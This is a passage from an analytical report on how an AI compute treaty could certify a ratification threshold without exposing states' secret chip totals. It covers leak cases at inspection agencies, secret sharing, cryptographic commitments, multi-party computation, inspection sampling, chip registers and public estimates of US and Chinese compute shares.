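Governments also pass on documents they have lawfully received. The IAEA sends its member states confidential reports on Iran, and journalists often see them almost at once. The Associated Press quoted from one on Friday 13 November 2026, the same day the Agency circulated it, as Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) shows. The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said such leaks frustrate him, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman blames the Agency, calling the leaks an intentional flaw in its management, in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

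The IAEA can't discipline a government as it would an employee, and dozens of delegations could be the source of any one leak.

Iran made a graver accusation in June 2025, the month Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. Unnamed sources told an Iranian news agency that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. They said the evidence was in documents Iranian agents had obtained from Israel. In July, an adviser to the speaker of parliament accused Grossi of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists and said Iran would no longer let him in, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025).

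Grossi called the accusations "lies" and said that the sites were already well known, according to The Jerusalem Post (2025). Iran has not proved its charge, but the head of its atomic energy organisation again says that Grossi relays information to Iran's enemies, as reported in Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

Within a few weeks, Iran and the Agency accused each other of misusing secret papers. In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, which Reuters obtained, the Agency said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* quotes Grossi as calling this "bad".

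On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, surely more because of the attacks than because of any leak. Grossi replied that a national law cannot change the Agency's obligations and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). His reply was legally sound, but it did not get the inspectors back in.

An inspectorate can hardly prove that it did not leak. If B's defence minister announced that A holds about 600 units, A could easily suspect the four officials who had read its declaration, even if B's analysts had worked out the figure from satellite images and chip sales. A record of everyone who opened the file would help clear the officials, but it could not show that none of them had talked.

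### Which defence fits which cause

| Cause | Example | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a grievance | Douma documents | Fewer readers, and an auditor who hears complaints |
| Staff with a second loyalty | UNSCOM | Inspectors whom no government employs, and split custody |
| Outsiders breaking in | IAEA in 2012, OPCW in 2018 | Offline storage and deletion |
| Members passing on what they receive | IAEA reports on Iran | Not sending members the figure |
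| Inference from published data | The OPCW's unnamed state | Publishing less |

Limiting the number of readers helps against more of these causes than any other rule for stored files. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows A's figure has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it in a given year, independently of the others. With n readers, the chance of at least one disclosure is

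1 − 0.99ⁿ

For four officials this is about 4 per cent. If 25 people in each of the other four governments also see the figure, it rises to 65 per cent. But a foreign intelligence service chooses its targets deliberately, and it needs to recruit only one of the four officials. The secretariat should therefore not publish the officials' names, although A would have to know them.

Offline storage means keeping the declarations on paper or on a computer that staff never connect to a network. This would make a remote break-in far harder. It is inconvenient for an inspectorate whose staff work with thousands of files every day, but five national totals fit on one sheet of paper in a safe. Offline storage does little against insiders, who can carry files out of the building, as happened when Henderson's files left the OPCW on a USB drive. Staff would also have to destroy old equipment so that it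 isn't forgotten, as a server at the IAEA was.

### Split custody

Under split custody, no single person can open a file. The simplest version is a safe with two locks, where different people hold the keys. A mathematical version, called secret sharing, divides the number itself among different people.

To split A's figure of 600 among four officials, a computer picks a random whole number from 0 to 1,008, say 437. It numbers the officials 1 to 4, calculates 600 + 437x for official number x, and gives that official the remainder after division by 1,009, a prime number. The four officials receive 28, 465, 902 and 330. Any two can recover the figure. For example, the first two subtract 28 from 465 to get 437, subtract 437 from 28 to get −409, and add 1,009 to get 600. One official alone learns nothing about the figure, because a share of 28 is equally consistent with every figure from 0 to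 1,008.

A thief who copies one official's share gets nothing useful, and the loss of a share doesn't destroy the record. A could also insist that the four officials come from different countries, so that two of them are less likely to have the same second loyalty. However, splitting protects the figure only in storage. If officials have to combine the shares to add up the total or compare the figure with A's evidence, they will see 600 and remember it.

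### A figure that anyone can memorise

Most rules for protecting documents assume that a leaker has to take a copy out. With marked copies, for example, the secretariat gives each reader a version with slightly different spacing or wording, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its reader. This might have helped those investigating the Douma leak.

It would not help with A's total, which is a single number that an official could remember and repeat without taking a document. The secretariat could give each reader a slightly different number, say 597, 601 and 604, but a leaker who said "about 600" would not reveal which version they had read. False numbers would also be dangerous because a few units might decide whether the aggregate crosses the threshold.

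Spoken leaks are hard to correct as well. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read from a confidential laboratory report for the OPCW's investigation of the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. As Al-Bab recounts, Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested that this had poisoned Skripal instead of the nerve agent that Britain and the OPCW had named. The OPCW then had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to test the laboratories. If a minister from B claimed that A held only 400 units, the secretariat could not refute this without revealing something about A's figure, and its silence might cast doubt on the certificate.

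### Deletion and later audit

The secretariat could erase the five declarations once it had certified the total. Anyone who hacked its systems later would not find them, and whatever officials remembered would become outdated as A bought more chips. A would have to trust that nobody had kept a backup, so it might ask for its own representative to watch the destruction.

Once the figures are deleted, no one can check the count, even if D comes to suspect that A declared too much or that an official added the figures wrongly. Negotiators could allow a period for challenges, perhaps a year, before the figures are deleted, but A's declaration would then be on file during the year when it was most sensitive.

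The secretariat could also return each declaration and keep only a cryptographic commitment to the number in it. An auditor could then ask state A for its declaration and check it against the commitment. If A had lied, it might claim to have lost its copy, so the treaty would need a penalty for failing to produce one. If the penalty were to remove A's units from the count, A could undo the treaty by not producing its declaration.

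It would be better for an independent auditor to check the figures and the addition before the secretariat issued the certificate. The treaty would then bar any challenge to its entry into force, and the secretariat could delete the declarations the same day. Members would lose the chance to correct an error found later, which is a real drawback, but they would not have to keep five valuable secrets safe for years. If the treaty also required a yearly minimum, the secretariat would need to hold only the latest set of figures.

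### Not collecting the figure

The surest defence is for the secretariat never to receive the exact figure. If A declared only "at least 550", neither an intruder nor a disloyal official could get 600 from the secretariat's files. This is also the only defence here that prevents officials from remembering the figure after they leave. A's own ministries and companies would still know it, and rivals could still estimate it from outside. A minimum set too low could leave the threshold uncertified, as wide bands can. To certify the total from exact figures without any official reading them, the secretariat would have to calculate with the figures while they stay sealed.

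## Certifying the sum without seeing the figures: cryptographic proposals

In the 1980s, cryptographers worked out the basic methods for calculating with sealed numbers. Certifying a compute threshold requires only simple arithmetic, since it means adding five figures and checking whether the sum is at least 800. Arms control researchers have mostly worked on the earlier step of sealing a declaration so that a state can't alter it later.

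### A sealed declaration for North Korea

The United States wanted North Korea to begin nuclear disarmament with a full list of its weapons, materials and sites. To North Korea, such a list could be used to target its sites if the talks collapsed. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed that North Korea write the whole declaration at the start but hand over only a cryptographic seal on it, short enough to fit on a piece of paper. North Korea would then reveal the declaration site by site as the talks progressed.

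The seal comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. Anyone can calculate a text's hash, but nobody can feasibly recover a text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. In a procedure called a commitment, the state first publishes only the hash, which binds it to the text without revealing the text. When the state later publishes the text, other governments hash it themselves, and if the results match, they know the state has not changed it.

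Hashing alone would not hide a short number such as 600, because B could hash every whole number from 0 to 2,000 in less than a second and see which result matched the one A published. A therefore attaches a long random number to its figure before hashing, and keeps that number secret until it opens the commitment. If the random number has 256 binary digits, B would have to try about 10⁷⁷ values for each possible figure. Philippe and colleagues also include a random number chosen by the inspectors, which proves that the state made its commitment after receiving it.

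To let North Korea open one site at a time, the researchers divide the country into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart. North Korea makes a commitment for every point, including empty ones. It hashes the commitments in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it publishes. To open a point, it reveals the contents and the 18 other hashes needed to recalculate the published one. The other points stay sealed. Because empty points also have commitments, nobody can use the commitments to count the sites, which the researchers expected to number 100 to 200.

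The grid also helps catch omissions. If the United States suspected a secret site, it would send the coordinates and North Korea would have to prove whether its declaration included that point. Inspectors could wait until a declared site's turn came, but would carry out a special inspection if the site was undeclared.

The earlier paper *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) aimed to confirm an upper limit on a country's total number of warheads, which is closer to a compute threshold. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) suggested that a state could use sealed declarations and satellite images of randomly chosen missile silos to show that the silos were empty.

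In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), Perry and Zhukov describe a prototype that their team showed to the US State Department in 2023. Each country would send the other a new commitment whenever it moved or repaired a warhead. It would attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the change follows the treaty's rules without revealing anything else.

All these schemes are for two countries checking each other, or for one country proving something about itself. Perry and Zhukov leave a version for several countries to future work. For a compute threshold, commitments would stop the five states from changing their figures, but someone would still have to add them up.

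### Adding figures that nobody sees

Secret sharing makes this possible. In the earlier example, the officials who each held a share of A's figure had to combine their shares before they could use the figure. But they can also add shares from different states without first recovering any state's figure.

Say three operators each run a computer, one appointed by A, one by B and one by a neutral body. State C, whose holding is 90, picks two random numbers, 4,321 and 8,002, and sends one to each of the first two operators. It sends the third operator 7,767, so that the three shares add up to 90 modulo 10,000, where only the last four digits of the sum count (4,321 + 8,002 + 7,767 = 20,090). The other states split their figures in the same way.

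| State | Holding | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 2,915 | 6,480 | 1,205 |
| B | 170 | 7,334 | 1,256 | 1,580 |
| C | 90 | 4,321 | 8,002 | 7,767 |
| D | 60 | 5,048 | 3,719 | 1,293 |
| E | 50 | 9,602 | 4,175 | 6,273 |
| Sum modulo 10,000 | 970 | 9,220 | 3,632 | 8,118 |

Each operator adds up its own column and announces only the result. The three results add up to 20,970, so the states hold 970 units in total. The first operator has seen only random numbers. Even if the first two combine their shares, they learn nothing about C's holding, because for every value from 0 to 9,999 there is a third share that would produce it. All three operators together could recover every state's figure.

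This kind of arithmetic lets a participant lower the total by entering a very large number. If B entered 9,900 instead of 170, it would have the same effect as entering −100, and the total would fall to 700. The operators therefore also have to check, without opening the entries, that each one is in a plausible range, such as 0 to 1,000.

### From a total to a yes or no

An exact total of 970 would give B an upper limit on A's holding. To avoid this, the operators can keep the total in shares and compare it with 800 in secret. This is one way to do it:

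1. One operator subtracts 800 from its share, so the shares now add up to 170. Before A joined, the total was 370 and the difference would have been −430, which is 9,570 modulo 10,000. For any realistic total, a difference below 5,000 means "met" and a larger one means "not met".
2. The operators jointly generate a random number that none of them knows, say 6,204. They hold it in shares, both as a whole and digit by digit. They add it to the difference and open the result, 6,374, which reveals nothing because the random number could have been anything from 0 to 9,999.
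3. The difference is below 5,000 only if the random number lies between 1,375 and 6,374. The operators check this digit by digit, still in shares, and open only the answer, "met".

The third step takes most of the work because operators can add shares without communicating but have to exchange messages whenever they multiply shared digits. With only five figures, the whole calculation should still take well under a minute.

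Cryptographers judge such a method by comparing it with an imaginary honest outsider who collects all the figures and announces only the answer. The method is secure if nobody can learn more, or do more damage, than they could with that outsider in charge. Negotiators can use the same comparison without following the mathematics. It also makes two limits clear: the answer would reveal something about the figures, and the outsider would have to believe whatever figures the states sent.

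### Payroll totals in Boston, trade figures at the UN

Employers in Greater Boston have used secure multi-party computation since 2016 to measure the pay gap between men and women. They had supported the study in principle but feared legal and commercial trouble if they handed over payroll data. According to *PETs in Practice*, an Open Data Institute case study by Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), organisations that might have held the data for them also feared lawsuits. Boston University resolved this by offering a method in which nobody would hold the data.

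Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party, as Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains. The third party adds the employers' random numbers together and sends only the sums to the university, which subtracts them to find the true combined totals. This is the method in the table above with two operators instead of three.

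The first round covered 69 companies with $11 billion in annual wages, and the 2021 round covered 134 companies with $17.4 billion, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that 101 organisations submitted 125,000 employee records for 2025, covering about 11 per cent of the area's employees. Massachusetts has chosen the university to build a platform for the wage reports that a new state law requires from employers with at least 100 staff.

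Adding five national totals would therefore be a much smaller job. But the Boston system assumes that both operators follow the rules. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the university and the council could in theory collude to uncover an employer's data, though their reputations and legal liability deter them. Employers accepted this risk for a pay study, but a government hiding its military capacity would want a method that still works when some operators cheat. Such methods exist, but they are slower and harder to explain.

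States have come closest to computing together in statistics. In a United Nations project, the statistical offices of the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Italy and Canada compared what one country recorded as exports with what its partner recorded as imports. They began with data from a UN trade portal, according to *National Statistics, Education and Transport*, a British government page. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, started a two-year project in April 2024 to design a shared system for confidential data. Its contractor, Cybernetica, has delivered a full specification and a small prototype, but the system is not yet in use. These projects show that public bodies from several countries can collaborate on such a system, but neither project involved figures that a defence ministry wanted to keep secret.

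### What "met" and "not met" give away

Even a one-word certificate lets members infer minimums for each other's figures. Once A has joined and the operators announce "met", A can subtract its own 600 from the threshold of 800 and learn that the others hold at least 200. B learns that the other four hold at least 630. If B, C, D and E pool their figures, they learn that A holds at least 430, the same minimum they would get from a secretariat's announcement.

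Repeated tests can reveal much more, depending on the order in which states ratify. In the order used so far, A joins last and brings the total to the threshold, so the earlier answers of "not met" reveal nothing about A. But if A ratifies first, followed by C, E and D, the total runs 600, 690, 740, 800, and it reaches the threshold when D joins. C, D and E can then compare the last two answers. Before D joined, A's holding plus the 140 held by C and E was less than 800, so A has less than 660. After D joined, A's holding plus 200 was at least 800, so A has at least 600. Four yes-or-no answers have placed A's holding within a range of 60 units, which is the size of D's holding, so the smaller the state that brings the total to the threshold, the more the answers reveal about the others.

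Letting states enter a new figure for each test would be worse, because the other four could choose their entries to work out A's figure. If they already knew that A held between 300 and 800 units, they could first enter a total of 250 and learn whether A had at least 550. By halving the range each time, they would find the exact figure in at most nine tests.

Commitments prevent this, because the operators can refuse an entry that doesn't match the one the state sealed when it ratified. Negotiators could also set fixed dates for the tests instead of running one after every ratification. If C, E and D all joined between two annual tests, they could learn only that A held between 600 and 799 units by pooling their figures. The treaty could require several new members before each test.

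The drawback is that the treaty might take effect up to a year after the states had reached the threshold. That delay seems acceptable for a treaty that may wait years for its last ratification anyway. Keeping failed tests secret would achieve little, because everyone would know the test date and notice that no certificate had appeared.

### A sealed number can still be false

The main objection to these proposals is that the cryptography does not check whether the figures entered are true. If A held 400 units but entered 600, the commitments would match and every proof would be valid, but the operators would be calculating correctly from a false figure and would certify a threshold that the states had not met.

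Secrecy makes such a lie harder to notice. If A had to publish its figure, or even show it to the secretariat, someone with a good independent estimate could object that 600 was far too high. If the figure is sealed, B's analysts might believe that A held 400 and, after pooling data with C, D and E, learn only that A had claimed at least 430, which is too close to their estimate to prove that A lied.

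Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any verification system "ultimately relies on accurate underlying data". They argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead inventories. Errors could lead to lost weapons, and foreign intelligence might notice if a government kept a second, false set of records.

This is fairly convincing for warheads but less so for compute. Under their scheme, a cheating government would have to invent a consistent history of movements and repairs for each false warhead, whereas a national compute total is a single number that is easy to make up. Governments also have no comparable inventory of privately owned chips, as the EU's incomplete data centre database shows. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover the details behind the total.

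### Opening a sample to inspectors

State A could make a separate commitment for each of its data centres, combine them as in the North Korean scheme and prove in zero knowledge that the data centres' figures add up to the total it enters. Speed should not be a problem, since the compute treaty would need only a few proofs. In Perry and Zhukov's prototype, a proof took about 33 minutes to produce and less than 25 milliseconds to check.

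Inspectors would then choose some of the sites at random, ask A to open the commitments for those sites, and count the chips there. Suppose A declares 60 sites with 10 units each, but 20 of the sites are invented. If the inspectors pick five sites, they have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one invented site. If they pick ten, the chance is almost 99 per cent. A would then reveal ten sites and at most 100 of its 600 units, while the rest of the list would stay sealed.

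Sampling is much less likely to catch small lies. If only one of the 60 sites were invented, five visits would expose it 8 per cent of the time, yet its ten units could decide a close count. Negotiators could require a margin, for example by certifying the treaty only when the declared total reached 850. A could also move the same chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, who would then need to visit the chosen sites at the same time or mark the chips they had counted.

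The task is still easier than in North Korea, because a state can't use hidden chips to inflate its total, so inspectors only have to confirm that the declared chips exist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think covert data centres may be hard to detect, and prefer to track chips from the factory. That difficulty matters little for entry into force, because hiding chips could only delay the treaty, and a state that wants delay can decline to ratify.

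### Registers and sales records

Inspectors can also check declarations against records that the state did not write. If manufacturers digitally signed the record of each batch of chips they sold, states could enter those records into the calculation. The operators could check the signatures without seeing the records, and count only the records with valid signatures. State A could then no longer invent 200 units without a manufacturer's help or a stolen signing key.

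Several proposals for AI agreements would create suitable records, though mainly to find hidden or smuggled chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a register of who is responsible for each advanced chip, with random audits. Under *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), inspectors would compare such a register with factories' output, customs papers and purchase data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let international inspectors check samples of sales data instead of all of it.

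These records have gaps. Chips often pass through server builders, distributors and resellers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concludes that tracing every chip's full path is not feasible. It proposes tracing a random sample through contracts, shipping papers and the receiving site's records. Even a perfect sales record doesn't show that a chip still works or is still in the country. A state with its own chip industry could also press its manufacturers to sign false records.

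A complete register would also undermine the secrecy it was meant to support, because whoever kept it could add up A's chips and arrive at 600. If each manufacturer kept only its own sales records instead, one that supplied most of A's chips would still know roughly how many A had, and so would any government that could demand that manufacturer's files.

Registers would be most useful for catching double counting. If state C rents chips located in state D, both might count them. The two states could compare their lists of serial numbers using private set intersection, which reveals only the entries that appear on both lists.

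In principle, the chips could also report on themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by responding to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, a security feature that keeps data protected while a chip processes it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the feature is so far better suited to checking single chips than whole clusters.

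For a first count, random inspections are the most practical answer to the false-input objection. They need no new chips or worldwide register, although A would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its data centres.

### Trust in the software and its operators

The five states also have to trust the program. A mistake or a hidden back door could leak A's figure or produce the wrong answer. Each state could write its own version from a published specification and test it on invented figures. The cryptographic standards are another source of suspicion. Perry and Zhukov combine an American hash function with a Russian one, so that a country would have to break both to change a sealed figure. But joining the two hashes end to end protects secrecy only if neither function leaks its input. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that can protect against both leaks and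 changes. None of these measures protects the computer on which A's officials enter its figure of 600, or prevents those officials from disclosing it.

Splitting control among operators protects against collusion, but one operator's failure can then block the result. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, had to void its 2025 election after one trustee lost his part of the decryption key. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that three trustees each held a part, and all three parts were needed to read the result. NDTV reports that the association will now require only two of the three, so one lost part will no longer stop an election, but two trustees could read the votes without the third.

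A compute treaty must choose between stronger secrecy and a guaranteed result. If the calculation needs every operator and a state runs one of them, no group of other states can read that state's figure. But that state can halt the count, perhaps after seeing the answer before anyone else. Other methods guarantee everyone an answer as long as fewer than half of the operators cheat, but a majority could combine its shares to read all the figures.

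In the example, giving A this power does the others little harm, because the treaty can't take effect without A anyway. Giving it to all five states would be more of a problem, because E could then block the certificate by switching off its computer, even though it holds only 50 units and the other four would reach the threshold without it.

### Explaining the certificate to a parliament

Anyone could check the Kyoto table by adding up its figures. With a cryptographic certificate, legislators would be asked to accept that their country had new legal obligations because a calculation on hidden numbers had found that the threshold was met. Few of them could check the calculation, and a government that disliked the result could easily cast doubt on it.

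In Boston the system took two years to set up, partly because the university had to explain it to wary employers. Himmelsbach and colleagues say a major reason the system succeeded was that its method was easy to explain, even though it offered weaker protection against dishonest operators. Five governments would have to weigh the same trade-off, with intelligence services among the likely attackers. A public trial with invented or already published figures would let officials check the system's answers by hand.

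The treaty would also need to specify who settles disputes about the certificate. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that computer code would carry out automatically, argues that they still need a trusted third party to arbitrate. For a compute threshold, the arbitrator could order the operators to repeat the calculation with the same committed figures, using different software and in front of observers. Getting the same answer would reveal nothing new, but if the answer was different, someone might have to open the five declarations to find out which was right.

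## What AI treaty proposals ask for, and what compute holders might accept

So far, each of the five invented states has had to supply only one number. Draft AI treaties would require much more, because they are meant to control how people use the chips, and inspectors can't do that without knowing where the chips are.

### Registers of chip clusters

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is one of the most detailed public drafts. It comes from If Anyone Builds It, a website linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft would require each state to give a new international agency a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would cover every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents,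 a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the requirement would affect almost any company with a serious AI data centre but few private owners.

For each cluster, the state registers the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

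The draft is less clear about who may read the register. The agency must keep declared training runs (the long computations that produce a model) confidential from other members unless it finds a violation. No article requires the same confidentiality for the register. A general duty to protect state and commercial secrets might cover it, but only one division of the agency has that duty. An article on testing models also lets the Director-General share "detailed information" with members or the public to reduce the chance of human extinction, and its wording doesn't limit that information to test results.

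A state would also have reason to worry that the register's list of locations would serve as a list of targets. As a last resort, the draft allows members to sabotage, seize or destroy chip clusters in a country if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. North Korea feared that declaring its nuclear sites would likewise give others a list of targets.

MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the two leading powers more access. It replaces a 15-member council with one made up initially of the United States and China. The agency shares information about declared training runs with both so that they can check it themselves, and they may pass sensitive information to other members they invite to their discussions. If A and B held these seats in the five-state example, they could see information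 about declared training runs in all five states, while C, D and E would depend on what A and B chose to share. The proposal lists the risk of verification leaking sensitive information as a drawback.

Baker and colleagues take confidentiality to mean mainly protecting models, data and code from theft. By that standard, declaring how many chips a state has is less sensitive than declaring what they are used for. This is probably right for companies, since a rival can't copy a model from a chip count, but less obviously right for governments, because the total indicates what a country could do in a crisis, however it uses its chips today.

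### Named states instead of a threshold

The MIRI web draft does not say what brings it into force, so it sets no compute threshold for entry into force. Its register could not be used to certify one either, because states submit it only after the treaty has taken effect.

The later version names two countries and treats the participation of both as essential. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also starts from named signatories, the NATO members and China. Finke asks when such an agreement should be relaxed. The conditions should be easy to verify and reflect the actual risk, but Finke notes that these aims usually conflict. Negotiators would have the same difficulty with a compute threshold. Officials can easily compare a sum with 800, but the sum is only a rough guide to whether the states that matter have joined.

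Current estimates of national shares are rough. Epoch AI, an American research organisation, uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else.

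If the threshold were a share of this total, it could not be met without the United States at any level above 28 per cent, and the United States could meet it alone at any level up to 72 per cent. China's participation would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90 per cent. A compute threshold can therefore require the United States to join, but it can't require China to join without also giving a veto to any group of other states with more than a tenth of the world's compute.

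Negotiators who want both countries in the treaty would do better to name them as required parties, with or without a threshold. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 44 states that must ratify it before it takes effect. Naming states requires no secret figures, but it gives each of them a veto, and that treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force.

### How good the public estimates are

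Analysts have measured national shares in several ways, with quite different results for China.

| What analysts counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute since 2022, by where the chips ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing clusters known in May 2025, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips sold in recent years, by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

The cluster figures in the middle row come from an older Epoch AI dataset. The Chinese ownership figure is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The American figure in that row covers only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025.

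A treaty that counted chips instead of operations per second would nearly double China's weight. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs data, gives China 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of its computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips. The same report puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent, so the gap is still widening.

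Epoch AI publishes the national shares without an error range, but its study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives an idea of the error for China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions. The study uses two kinds of evidence to estimate how many chips they had moved by the end of 2025.

The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. The researchers lower this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raise it to account for undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. They think the share detected could be from 10 to 80 per cent. The second estimate multiplies the number of illicit sellers in China by the amount each sells, which gives about 700,000. Combining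 the two gives a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly compatible with this one. They provide weaker support than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the Center's method.

The chips in the smuggling allegations alone equal about a quarter of the compute China made or imported legally, which implies a legal total of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives a Chinese total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, and that range assumes the 1.2 million is exactly right. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, puts the world total at 17.1 million, while Epoch AI's smuggling study implies about 22 million. With a world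 total of 20 million, China's share would be between about 7 and 14 per cent.

The same uncertainty has a much smaller proportional effect on the American share. If China really had 14 per cent instead of 10, and all the extra chips had been wrongly credited to the United States, the American share would fall only from 72 to 68 per cent.

### How much is still secret

Little of the US commercial compute total is still secret. Analysts publish estimates of individual companies' chips and of one supplier's deliveries. Epoch AI estimates that in one quarter Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, about 65 per cent more than in the quarter before. The main things still hidden are the exact total, the military's share and who is using the chips.

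China has more undisclosed information about its compute left to protect. In a February 2026 note, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the available data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds and left out planned Chinese clusters for lack of information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate, which suggests that outside experts aren't sure it does.

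But analysts can study individual Chinese sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent as much computing capacity as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese records also reveal information that Beijing might prefer to keep confidential. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling.

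Public estimates might be enough to certify some thresholds. If a treaty required its ratifiers to hold half the world's compute, American ratification would clearly meet the threshold, and the United States wouldn't have to declare anything. Secret declarations are worthwhile only when the estimates leave doubt about whether the total has reached the threshold. China might still object to a treaty that relied on an American organisation's figures.

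### What an official total would add

A state that declares its compute reveals new information even if analysts have already estimated the total. Suppose analysts think state A holds 650 units and A declares 600. They learn that their method overstated A's compute by about 8 per cent, and they can correct next year's estimate, and perhaps their estimates for other countries, without further information from A.

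#### The largest companies' chips

If chips count toward their owner's country, the American total is at most 95 per cent of the world's compute, because Chinese companies own 5 per cent. The five largest American owners hold 71 per cent of the world's compute, so they account for about three-quarters or more of the American total.

In a smaller country, the total could let one company closely estimate its main rival's compute. If B's two largest owners had 120 and 35 of its 170 units, the second could subtract its own 35 from the total and conclude that the first had at most 135, which is only 12.5 per cent too high.

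A national total reveals less about who leads in AI, because most leading developers rent their chips. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. An American total would reveal more about these cloud companies than about either developer. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute also goes to users other than the top developers.

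#### Growth between reports

World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a typical state's holdings would rise by about a third between the 90-day updates in MIRI's web draft. B would go from 170 units to about 228. If it reported 180 instead, A could infer that export controls or a shortage of electricity or money had slowed B's growth.

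After two years at that rate, the old figure of 600 units would be less than a tenth of what A then held. Rivals could extrapolate from it, but their error would grow every year.

A fixed threshold that started at 80 per cent of the world's compute would be 24 per cent a year later. But growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, the threshold would fall to 32 per cent after a year.

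#### China's smuggled chips

An accurate Chinese total would show Washington roughly how well its export controls were working. American officials could subtract their estimate of legal imports and domestic production, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, from the declared total. A declaration of 1.6 million would imply that about 400,000 were smuggled, and one of 2.4 million would imply 1.2 million. The accuracy of the result would depend on their estimate of China's legal supply, but they already know a lot about American exports.

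A register like MIRI's would reveal much more. Nvidia could compare the serial numbers with its sales records, find the first buyer of each chip smuggled into China and help prosecutors trace the route. Beijing would therefore be exposing its companies' suppliers, though not admitting to a breach of its own law, since Epoch AI notes that selling these chips inside China is not illegal.

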